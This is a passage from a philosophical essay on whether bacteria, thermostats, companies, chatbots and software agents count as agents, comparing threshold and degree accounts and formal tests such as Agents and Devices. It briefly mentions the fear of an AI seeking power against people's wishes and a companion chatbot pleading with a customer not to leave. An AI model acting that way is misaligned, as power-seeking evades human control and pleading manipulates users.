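Tyler Burge also sets a low threshold in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), but he focuses on how a creature produces its behaviour rather than how it keeps itself in existence. On his view, a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating its cilia, has primitive agency even though it has no perceptions or intentions. Symons and Abumusab point out that Burge, like Barandiaran and colleagues, requires the whole organism to carry out the behaviour and not one of its subsystems, so neither a knee jerk nor digestion counts. Burge's natural norms are standards for how well a creature performs its functions, and they apply even if the creature could never understand them.

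The whole-organism requirement matches what most people would say about reflexes, but it is hard to apply precisely. Burge requires the behaviour to come from the creature's central capacities, and a paramecium has no brain to be the centre. Barandiaran and colleagues have a similar problem. They deny that an agent can leave its regulation to a separate controller that follows a fixed norm, but they leave open how to treat a reflex that benefits the organism and operates independently of the rest of it. Symons and Abumusab suggest that the requirement may not apply to artifacts.

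### Goals that come from learning

Burge's paramecium and the protocell give us little reason to regard a computer program as an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, however, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are minimal agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not.

In supervised learning, engineers give a program examples together with the correct outputs. A spam filter learns from emails that people have already labelled. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out different outputs and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Suppose a program is learning to find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the exit. Turning left at the first junction brings no immediate reward, but it lets the program reach the exit later, so the program gradually learns to turn left.

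Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for agency. The spam filter and the maze program both meet them, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin thinks these conditions are too broad, since a spam filter does not seem to be an agent. Unlike the filter's training, the maze program's reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning its usefulness as a means to something else. The maze program exploits the effects of its outputs on its later inputs to do well over a series of steps, whereas marking one email as spam does not normally help the filter deal with the next. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives a system goals.

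Barandiaran and colleagues would object that the maze program is only optimising a reward that an engineer chose. Butlin's supporters could reply that the bacterium did not choose its goals either. Natural selection favoured bacteria that swam towards food, much as training favoured programs that turned left.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, reject this comparison. They ground norms in how a system maintains itself now, not in the evolutionary history that produced it. If a chemical accident produced an exact copy of a bacterium, the copy would have no ancestors, so evolution would not have selected any of its traits. But sugar would still keep it alive and poison would still kill it. It seems odd to deny that the copy could succeed or fail in finding food, which supports Barandiaran and Rama's view of bacteria. However, the example does not show that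 self-maintenance is the only source of goals, and Butlin needs only one other.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a different threshold. It defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and it explicitly allows for artificial agents. A maze program that simulates and compares routes before it moves would have a good claim to agency, but one that had only learned which turn to make at each junction would not. The bacterium would probably fail as well, so a threshold can include some fairly simple programs and still exclude a living cell.

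### Two verdicts on chatbots

Two pairs of philosophers have applied the same three conditions to language models and reached opposite conclusions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find that a language model does not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity and only partly meets the condition of asymmetry. Symons and Abumusab find that chatbots meet all three at the level of conversation. The two pairs mostly agree about how the technology works but interpret the conditions differently.

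Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a system is an individual only if it produces itself, or at least sustains itself. People build a language model and keep it running, and nothing the model does in a conversation contributes to either. It is also hard to say what the system would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

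Symons and Abumusab require only a "distinguishable identity". A conversation involves at least two distinguishable parties, and it would be strange to deny that people have conversations with chatbots. Symons and Abumusab argue that insisting only agents can take part in a real conversation would assume the point in dispute.

They are right about that, but being able to tell the parties apart is a very weak requirement. A ventriloquist's dummy has a name, a voice and opinions that differ from the ventriloquist's, and an audience can easily tell the two apart. Symons and Abumusab could answer that the dummy fails the asymmetry condition, because the ventriloquist is the source of everything it says. That is a good answer, but it means that the individuality condition itself excludes almost nothing. It also differs from the condition that Barandiaran and colleagues defended with their regress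 argument, which was meant to exclude identities that depend on somebody else picking them out.

The two sides are closest on asymmetry. Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots shape the conversation by adjusting their replies according to internal constraints. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a language model is basically reactive, since it does nothing until prompted. This objection is not enough on its own, because the 2009 definition allows an agent to be active only some of the time, and a dog that comes when its owner calls is still acting. Barandiaran and Almendros also concede that each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. The effect is stronger in a software agent, especially one that also plans and evaluates its own output. They accept that such a system comes closer to meeting the condition, because it partly creates the situation it then responds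 to.

Symons and Abumusab disagree most with Barandiaran and Almendros about norms. Symons and Abumusab give the example of Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind with 23 built-in rules for ethical conversation. Sparrow regulates its replies by these rules, and chatbots in general adapt to what people expect in a conversation. For Barandiaran and Almendros, such rules belong to the people who built them in. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce an error that engineers have defined. Bad answers don't threaten the model's existence, so it makes no difference to the model whether it answers well or badly.

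Barandiaran and Almendros add that a language model does not notice its mistakes unless somebody asks it to check. This is the weakest part of their case, because they also describe "reasoning" models into which engineers have built planning and self-evaluation. But their main argument does not depend on this claim, because a model that checks its own work could still be using someone else's standards.

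Barandiaran and colleagues count norms that a child learns from other people once the child has taken them over, so a chatbot is not excluded merely because its rules came from outside. A child who has learned not to interrupt may lose friends or feel embarrassed after breaking the rule. Breaking a rule during training also affects a chatbot, since the algorithm then changes the chatbot's parameters. The strict reading excludes the chatbot only because this change does not help to sustain the system that broke the rule.

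The negative verdict applies the 2009 definition correctly. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly require a self-defined identity and norms that the system generates or makes its own. Symons and Abumusab, who prefer to think of agency in kinds and degrees, describe the agents in that paper as "simply identifiable systems" that regulate their interactions in a regular or rule-guided way, which leaves out the requirements that make the definition demanding. They are right that agency need not be biological and that we can look for it at different levels, but the definition requires a self-sustaining network at whichever level we choose.

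Symons and Abumusab's version is more fairly treated as a proposal for a lower threshold, but that threshold may be too low. We can tell a vending machine apart from its customers, it releases a drink only when its internal conditions are met, and it follows built-in rules about prices. If these facts are enough for minimal agency, then a vending machine is an agent. Symons and Abumusab might accept this and say that its agency is very slight, but a threshold that includes vending machines is not much help in deciding whether a chatbot differs from ordinary machinery.

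### Does an agent have to maintain itself?

The disagreement over chatbots therefore depends largely on whether self-maintenance is necessary for agency. The best reason to think so is that self-maintenance explains how an outcome can be good or bad for the system itself. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may die, whereas a clock that runs slow is a problem only for its owner. If nothing is good or bad for a machine, it is hard to say why its goal belongs to it and not to its designer.

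One objection is that people do many things that do not help keep them alive. Tomczyk mentions writing a book, watching a film and voting. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a person maintains more than a body. On their account, each of us is also a network of habits, which lasts only because we keep acting on it. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher helps preserve that identity by struggling to write a good paper.

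This reply works well for the philosopher but less well for a smoker trying to quit, who acts to end a habit. We could say that quitting preserves some other part of the smoker's identity, such as the wish to be a responsible parent. But if every goal counts as maintaining some part of a person, the requirement no longer excludes anything people do and becomes difficult to test.

If a dog no longer needed food, could not be injured and would stay exactly as it was even if it did nothing, most people would still say that it fetched a stick when it ran after one and brought it back. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that its habit of fetching would fade without practice. But the dog runs to get the stick, and it would run for the same reason if the habit could never fade. The example suggests that self-maintenance explains why agents exist in nature but is not part of what it is to act.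 It will not persuade someone who thinks that such a dog would have no reason to do anything.

An agent may not need to be alive, even if it must maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues think life is not necessary for agency, though it is sufficient, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions. They think a network of habits or patterns of brain activity might also qualify, and they encourage roboticists to look for artificial versions. Tomczyk expects that an artificial agent would function just like a living organism without being alive in the biological sense.

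Suppose a program had to earn the money for its own computing time, and its parts depended on one another and shut down whenever it could not pay. If it changed how it worked when its funds ran low, the claim that it had norms of its own would be much more plausible than it is for Sparrow. An engineer would still have designed it, but its continued existence would depend on its own success.

### The test cases

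The bacterium and the dog both meet Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, as does a newborn baby that turns its head to feed. One advantage over the high threshold is that we can reach this result without deciding what a dog or a baby can believe.

A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because it changes the conditions in the room by switching on the heater. It still fails the definition, because a person chose the temperature and the thermostat will last for years whether the room is warm or cold.

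The self-driving car fails for the same reason, although it was a good candidate under the high threshold. Barandiaran (2025) distinguishes things like rocks, which hold together without doing anything, from things that last only as long as energy flows through them. He places robots nearer to the rocks, since they can channel energy but rely on people for their design and continued existence. A car that drove itself to a charging station would be regulating its energy supply, but a car with a flat battery stays intact and can be recharged a month later, whereas a bacterium that has used up its energy soon begins to break down. The anti-lock brakes have an additional problem, because they are a subsystem of the car and respond to the wheels by a fixed rule.

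Tomczyk would allow a different answer for the driver and the car together. She argues that a person and an artifact form a single agent when each continuously affects the other during a task. But she also says that the pair meets the conditions for agency because of the living person. It is simpler to call the driver the agent and the car a sophisticated tool, unless the two together do something that this description cannot explain.

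The company does better, because its sales pay for its staff, its staff make the products it sells, and it goes bankrupt if this cycle breaks down. It also sets many of its own rules. Tomczyk concludes that some groups meet the three conditions. John Mingers, whom she discusses, objects that a group does not produce its members, who can leave at any time and belong to several groups at once. Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating a social system as made up of communications rather than people, since one communication leads to another. Mingers replied that Luhmann never adequately explained how these communications arise from the people involved. The definition is somewhat easier for the company to meet than Mingers's standard, because it requires processes that sustain one another but does not require the company to produce its employees.

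The chatbot fails the definition, even if it seems to be protecting itself. A "virtual girlfriend" might plead with a customer not to end the conversation, and the character does exist only while people talk to it. But nothing in the underlying program depends on whether this customer stays. If the customer leaves, the company loses a dollar a minute. On Symons and Abumusab's weaker reading, the chatbot is a minimal social agent whether it pleads or not.

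The software agent meets the asymmetry condition more fully than the chatbot, but it fails on individuality and normativity unless it also maintains itself. For Butlin, whether it is an agent depends on how engineers trained it. If it learned by reinforcement to take steps that were useful only because of what they made possible later, it has a goal of its own and is a minimal agent, even though it would lose nothing by failing to repair the program.

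## One threshold or degrees of agency

A software agent that repairs a program has a good claim to be an agent if agency requires beliefs and desires, but a poor one if agents have to maintain themselves. Symons and Abumusab think that, at least in the ethics of AI, it is a mistake to look for any threshold, because agency comes in kinds and degrees.

### The case against thresholds

One of Symons and Abumusab's objections to thresholds for agency is that they misclassify animals and people. If agents must act rationally, then dolphins, bonobos and human infants may not be agents, and it isn't obvious that adults always are. They give the example of a young child or a chimpanzee who grabs a toy from someone else to play with it. The child or chimpanzee may not understand the consequences, but still takes the toy on purpose.

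This complaint counts only against demanding thresholds. The child and the chimpanzee easily pass the low threshold that Barandiaran and colleagues set. The complaint also seems to depend on a boundary of its own, since anyone who says that a theory wrongly excludes infants is saying that infants are agents. Symons and Abumusab could say instead that the theory gives infants no agency when they have some, but we would still want to know where the boundary between some and none lies.

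Symons and Abumusab also argue that a single verdict hides differences between contexts. They think the same self-driving car can have more agency on a highway than in a crowded city centre, because it has less to keep track of on the highway. It may also be good at moving through space but have little or no social agency. If an ambulance has to get past on a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement. The same manoeuvre might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. In 2024, Symons and Abumusab thought Tesla's autopilot did not readily adapt to such norms.

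These are probably not differences in agency. A tourist from San Francisco may not know what to do when an ambulance comes up behind her in Lisbon. She is a less competent driver there than at home, but she is no less an agent. She lacks local knowledge, and we can describe the car's problem in the same way. Threshold accounts can also allow for context. On Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, for instance, a cell can be an agent in one interaction and not in another.

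Symons and Abumusab's most important complaint is that thresholds hinder moral assessment. After a car crash, we want to know how far to blame the driver and how far to blame the developers. They argue that we must first distinguish the car's decisions from the driver's, and that we are less likely to do so if we have already decided that the car is not an agent. If we accept degrees and kinds of agency, we can look for the point at which the software chose one course over another and ask why. This is good advice for investigating a crash, but someone who denies that the car is an agent could follow it too. They also don't extend the argument to moral responsibility itself, since they write that an agent either is or is not morally responsible for an action, even if it shares the responsibility with others.

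### What the anti-lock brakes show

Symons and Abumusab use anti-lock brakes to show why human psychology is a poor guide to the agency of artifacts. We can set out their reasoning as follows:

1. When a wheel is about to lock, the control module releases and reapplies the brake pressure faster than the driver could notice.
2. No driver could do this unaided, so the brakes have a capacity that goes beyond human agency.
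3. The driver cannot be morally responsible for decisions that the module makes too fast for human consciousness.
4. Therefore, we cannot assign responsibility simply by looking for the kind of agency that we associate with human psychology.

They add that the brakes extend or supplement the driver's agency. The conclusion is reasonable, but it does not follow that the brakes have agency of their own. A circuit breaker cuts off the current faster than anyone could notice a fault. We don't hold the householder responsible for exactly when it trips, because the householder has no control over the timing. This explanation doesn't depend on the circuit breaker having agency, and it works for the driver too.

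The third step also needs some qualification. People can be responsible for the results of very fast processes they knowingly set off. Someone who fires a gun is not conscious of the powder igniting, but is still responsible for the shot. A driver who brakes hard while relying on the module may likewise be responsible for stopping the car, though not for each change in pressure.

The example does show that an artifact can far exceed us in one respect while lacking other abilities altogether. To rank the brakes and a dog on a single scale, we would have to decide how much speed makes up for being unable to want anything. It seems better to compare them on each ability separately.

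### Five dimensions

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does this by giving each system an "agency profile", which consists of its position on five dimensions.

The most basic dimension of agency is goal-directedness. A system has a minimal degree of it if it aims for certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung understands "aims for" in Dennett's way, so it is enough that attributing the goal helps us predict, understand or control the system. A bacterium and a chess program qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. A system with a higher degree represents how valuable an outcome would be and, separately, which actions would lead to it. A system that acts from habit has learned only that a certain action tends to bring a reward. Experimenters can test for the difference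 by training an animal to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing. If the animal presses less even before the lever has delivered any more of the food, it was probably pressing to get the food rather than just out of habit.

Autonomy is the ability to function without someone else's deliberate intervention. Animals start moving by themselves, whereas a chatbot runs only when prompted. A system is more autonomous the more its behaviour depends on what it has learned rather than on its design or genes. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they develop new preferences during their lives.

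The third dimension is direct impact, which Dung calls efficacy. A chatbot that only produces text has none, because a person has to act on what it writes. A system that acts under human supervision has some, and a robot that achieves its goals in the physical world without help has a lot. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have less agency in this respect, but stresses that they are agents and score highly on the other four dimensions.

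To plan long-term, a system must have learned that a step can be useful because of what it makes possible later, a condition Dung takes from Butlin. The further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores. Scrub jays and programs trained by reinforcement learning reach the minimum.

Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different desires and revise in light of evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals can too. Dung describes all five dimensions without mentioning consciousness, but leaves open whether a system could in fact score highly on all of them without being conscious.

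This account still has a threshold. Dung argues that a system needs minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on any of the other dimensions, so without it the system is not an agent. A robot that chose all its movements at random might start moving by itself and knock things over, but it would not be pursuing a goal. Among systems above this threshold, Dung counts one as having more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system will meet this condition, and Dung does not add up the scores to rank them.

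### Sebo's three levels

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on the moral status of animals and AI, divides agency into levels. Facal reports the version Sebo presented in May 2026. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which we associate most with adult humans, adds the capacity to reflect on beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons.

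*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which Sebo co-wrote, distinguished reflective agents, which can endorse their own beliefs and desires, from rational agents, which can also assess them. Sebo's newer scheme merges these two and adds a bottom level that includes a wide range of living things.

Each of Sebo's levels includes the one below it, whereas Dung's dimensions are largely independent of one another. Levels are easier to use, but they are awkward for systems that acquire abilities in an unusual order. A software agent may be able to criticise its own plan, which looks like rational agency, while people still disagree about whether it has beliefs and desires. Sebo could reply that criticising a plan is a sign of rational agency only if real beliefs and desires are behind it. We would then have to settle whether the system has them before we could assign it a level.

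Sebo concludes that we should ask which capacities matter for the question we are trying to answer, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. But a system must still meet certain conditions to reach each of Sebo's three levels of agency, so the account has three thresholds instead of one.

### A difference in kind?

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that the traditional thresholds are too closely modelled on human beings, but want to replace them with a better one. They see a "categorical difference" between a system that has some agent-like qualities and a system that is an agent, because we treat the two differently. For example, the owner of a cat that pushes things off tables cannot predict exactly what it will do, but can anticipate the range of things it might do and stops leaving mugs there. By contrast, they write, we rely on machines but do not trust them.

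These examples don't establish a difference in kind. We would also move the mugs if the table wobbled, and we don't trust the cat with the mugs even though it is an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mean the trust we place in rational and moral agents, so it can't mark the boundary of agency in general.

Their threshold model is more informative. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, what an agent does and which goals it forms always depend on three factors:

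- its accessible history, which is what this individual has learned and achieved over time;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways in which it can interact with its surroundings;
- its external environment.

An agent's actions in turn change its environment, add to its history and may extend its repertoire. Agents start with goals that nature or a designer gave them, but they later form new ones. A capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds. From what we know about capuchins in general, we can predict roughly what this one will do, but its exact behaviour also depends on its own history.

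Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude bacteria from their model of agency because they think a single-celled organism's reaction to something like light depends entirely on its kind and not on anything it has learned as an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues would count the same organism as an agent because it regulates itself.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the model to two systems from 2023. One was Coscientist, a language model that designed and ran chemistry experiments using laboratory equipment, a web search tool, a document reader and a program for running code. It could affect the physical world, but it lacked an accessible history because it kept nothing from one experiment to the next, and its repertoire was not adaptive because it could not add to its four tools.

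The other system was a simulated town called Smallville, whose characters stored their experiences, summarised them a few times per simulated day and made plans based on them. A user prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of them invited more, and those who accepted the invitation changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that these characters fit the model within the simulation, though not yet in the real world. They suggest that a system with Smallville's memory and an expandable set of Coscientist's tools could be an agent, and that such systems might already exist by the time their paper appeared.

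### Degrees with a cut-off

A property can come in degrees and still have a cut-off. Blood alcohol rises gradually, but the law sets a limit for drivers, which a parliament can change. Temperature is also continuous, but water at normal pressure freezes at 0 °C regardless of what anyone decides. If the difference between agents and other systems is categorical, it should resemble the freezing point. Yet a system can remember more or less of its past and extend its repertoire a little or a lot, and Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not show that anything changes abruptly at a particular point.

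AbuMusab's *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* argues that agency probably developed gradually over thousands of years, so it is unreasonable to treat it as something a creature either has or lacks. But flight also evolved gradually, and it is still true that sparrows can fly and penguins cannot. The paper itself uses a threshold when it discusses whether chatbots can hold a conversation, which is a sensible way to treat an ability that comes in degrees. A chatbot must respond sensibly and relevantly more than half the time, and AbuMusab suspects that about 70% would be acceptable.

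The three conditions that Symons and Abumusab use to argue that chatbots are minimal agents also set a threshold, because Barandiaran and colleagues proposed them as necessary and jointly sufficient. Symons and Abumusab could answer that they object only to thresholds based on adult human psychology, and that the minimal conditions leave room for variation among the systems that meet them. That would be reasonable, but it would still be a threshold account, with a low threshold and degrees of agency above it.

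Another option is to treat the conditions themselves as matters of degree. Facal reports that Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, did this with almost the same three conditions. She found rudimentary forms of all three in reinforcement learning systems and concluded that AI has agency-like capacities to varying degrees. At the same symposium, Barandiaran used his conditions to argue that current AI may be intelligence without agency. The two could agree about how a system works and still disagree about whether a rudimentary form of a condition is enough for agency.

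*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) combines a threshold with degrees of agency. To be an agent, a system must have standing intent, perceive its situation, appraise what is significant, select actions within constraints, and revise what it does in response to feedback. Each of these may be only partly developed, but none may be missing. Once a system meets this minimum, other features determine its degree of agency.

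Agency needs some minimum requirement. Van Lier shows why in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, which criticises a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders on which anything that initiates a change in its environment is an agent. By this definition, a man called Jan and an earthquake are both agents, so calling Jan an agent tells us no more than calling him a cause. The criticism does not apply to everything Floridi and Sanders say, because they also require agents to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and an earthquake does not adapt.

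### What makes something a dimension of agency?

Writers who accept degrees of agency disagree about what the degrees measure. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose components are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Dung's list omits generality, the ability to act in many domains, but includes acting for reasons, which theirs does not. A program that plans very well at chess and can do nothing else would therefore rank higher on one list than on the other. If speed were a dimension, anti-lock brakes would have a higher degree of agency than dogs in that respect.

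Dung defends the five dimensions as useful. They apply to both living things and machines, they match how philosophers and scientists use the word "agency", and researchers can use them to reach fairly definite, testable answers. They also avoid reducing agency to intelligence or sentience. These are advantages, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list seems to share most of them, so they don't show that Dung's list is the right one.

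Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a better reason for grouping capacities together. They list representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy, and call these a connected "functional kind" because each capacity uses others. A system that represents its options and has a goal can estimate how well each option would serve the goal, use these estimates to choose, and correct them if the result is not what it expected.

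Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner are both agents with very limited profiles. The larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when there is enough dust. A grain of sand in a current might move in much the same pattern as the larva, but it does not use anything it detects to accomplish a task.

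This explains why speed should not be on the list, since it does not help connect the other capacities. It also suggests that a single capacity may not amount to any agency. A security camera can represent a room in great detail without having any goals. If the capacities matter because of how they work together, the camera has no agency, only a component that an agent could use. Chai and Railton set a lower minimum, placing even a motion-sensitive light switch at the very bottom of the scale, but their own reason for grouping the capacities supports a higher one.

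### Scoring a cat and a software agent

Suppose we accept Dung's five dimensions and score a cat and a software agent from 0 to 5 on each. The scores below are invented.

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Direct impact | Long-term planning | Acting for reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Software agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

The totals are equal, so a rule based only on the total would treat the two alike. If an agent must score at least 2 on every dimension, only the software agent qualifies. If it must score at least 3 on the first two dimensions, only the cat does. By Dung's own test, both are agents because both are goal-directed, and neither has more agency overall because each scores higher than the other on two dimensions.

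The equal totals mean very little. If we scored planning out of 10 and doubled both planning scores, the software agent would lead by 16 to 14. If we did this for autonomy instead, the cat would lead by 17 to 15. Neither the cat nor the software agent would have changed. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) examines this kind of problem for concepts such as democracy and welfare, whose dimensions we may have to measure on different kinds of scale. For example, we could measure how far ahead a system plans in hours, but we might only be able to rank systems by how well they reflect on their reasons, and it makes no sense to add hours to a place in a ranking.

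D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, compare combining several dimensions into one verdict with combining people's preferences into a collective choice. A different voting system can produce a different winner even if voters' preferences stay the same. Similarly, we can agree on all ten scores and still disagree about which of the two is an agent.

Most people are more confident that cats act than they are in any theory. If the scores are right, this is a good reason to reject "at least 2 on everything" as a general definition of agency. But many other rules include the cat, and some of them also include the software agent, so our confidence about cats is not enough to choose among them.

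Which features of agency matter can depend on why we are asking whether a system is an agent. Dung considers the fear that an AI system might seek power against people's wishes. Goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact and planning seem relevant to that danger, but it is unclear whether acting for reasons is. Someone who wants to know whether a system's interests matter morally might care most about whether it can reflect on those interests and endorse them. Direct impact would matter much less, since people with locked-in syndrome do not lose their moral status. Using the same rule for both questions would therefore be a mistake.

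*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts systems into five levels by whether the user acts as an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. A developer can move a program from one level to another without changing its abilities, for example by making it ask for approval before each step. The scale helps designers decide how much to involve the user, but it was not meant to show whether the program has goals of its own.

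Doctors face a similar problem when they judge whether a patient can make a medical decision. They need a yes-or-no answer, but the underlying abilities come in degrees. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* points out, some people have only some of the mental capacities of ordinary adults. If doctors wrongly judge that a patient has the capacity to decide, they fail to protect someone who needs it, and if they wrongly judge that the patient lacks it, they take away the patient's power to direct their own life. Where the cut-off should be depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Some bioethicists would therefore require more ability for riskier decisions, although others disagree.

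The purpose has to determine which dimensions count and how high a system must score on them. Facal reports that the ethicist Dominic Martin recommended starting with the normative question at stake, such as responsibility or governance. The scores themselves do not depend on the purpose, since wanting to regulate a program does not change whether it can plan a week ahead. It is also safer to choose the rule before looking at the scores, because anyone who already knows them can pick a rule that favours the cat or the software agent.

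## Testing a system against a threshold

Nobody measured the scores for the cat and the software agent. We need a way to find out whether a given system pursues goals before we can replace those scores with measured ones or apply any of the thresholds. Researchers at DeepMind have made several formal proposals, which draw heavily on Dennett's intentional stance.

### Goal or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour. We can describe a system as a device by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, or as an agent by giving a goal and assuming that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. Each description makes some behaviours more likely than others, so after watching the system we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is an agent.

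As a simplified case, suppose we start with a probability of 0.1 that a system is an agent, and then watch it make ten moves. Each move had a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and 0.5 under the device hypothesis.

Probability of all ten moves if it is an agent: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

Probability of all ten moves if it is a device: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

Probability that it is an agent, given the moves: (0.1 × 0.349) / (0.1 × 0.349 + 0.9 × 0.00098) ≈ 0.975

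No single move is strong evidence, but together they multiply the odds by about 357.

Now suppose we replace the device model with a better one, which also gives each move a probability of 0.9. Both hypotheses now explain the moves equally well, so the moves are no longer evidence for either, and the probability falls back to 0.1. The system has not changed, and we got 0.975 only because our first device model was poor.

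Orseau and colleagues average over many device models instead of relying on one. In the most general version of their method, a rule's weight halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose the better rule is so complicated that it gets only 1% of the weight within the device hypothesis, and the original rule gets the other 99%. The probability that the system is an agent is then about 0.90. The goal explanation does well in this case because any device rule that matches it is much more complicated.

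This explains their verdicts on the thermostat and AlphaGo. A thermostat is on the borderline because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the current position. A full description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" takes only a few words. A purely reactive system can therefore be an agent by this test.

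However, if any computer program can serve as a device rule, one of those programs will contain the goal and work out how to achieve it. Orseau and colleagues recognise that this limits how strongly the test can favour the agent description, and suggest counting a program's computing time as well as its length. The difficulty also suggests that a system can be both an agent and a device, since a program that plans its route to a goal fits both descriptions.

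They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They started by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the triangle was an agent heading for one of the balloons and that it was a device reacting to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was an agent rose to about 0.999. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent hypothesis was more probable only if they allowed for changes of goal.

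The results depend on which explanations the method includes. The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, but its list of possible goals did not include "avoid walls". The method also has no third option besides agent and device, so after 100 random moves it gave a probability of 0.92 to a device, even though neither hypothesis predicted the moves well.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the method considers only what a system actually does. They give the example of a rock that reduces the flow of water through a pipe perfectly, but only because it happens to be the right size to block the pipe. The example is not very damaging, because "it stays where it is" is a simple device description of the rock. But the general objection is sound, because two systems can behave identically under normal conditions even though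 only one would change its behaviour if conditions changed.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if giving its actions different effects would lead it to change its policy, the rule it uses to select actions.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery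 that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

Experimenters can also find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it has no reason to adjust at all. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify the agents and their goals, given a set of variables and some idealised assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice. The proof does not cover agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot helper want exactly the same thing, the procedure treats them as one agent.

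We can apply the test to a thermostat by rewiring its heater to cool the room when it is on. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, an ordinary thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent because its rule stays the same when the heater's effect changes.

A second thermostat records how the temperature changes after it switches the heater on or off, and chooses whichever setting has recently brought the room closer to 20 °C. It makes the same mistake at first, but its records soon change. It then leaves the heater off when the room is cold and turns it on when the room is too warm, so it passes the test. Before we changed the wiring, both thermostats behaved the same way, so nobody could have told them apart just by watching.

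A company can pass too. Kenton and colleagues point out that it would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A bacterium meets Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of a minimal agent but probably fails this test, because it would keep swimming towards sugar even if sugar became poisonous.

### Does training count as part of the system?

An ordinary thermostat does not adapt to the reversed heater, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say, a reinforcement learning program whose parameters no longer change will not usually adapt to new effects of its actions, but training would have produced a different program if the actions had had those effects then. They think simple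 agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so we should often include that process when we look for goal-directed behaviour.

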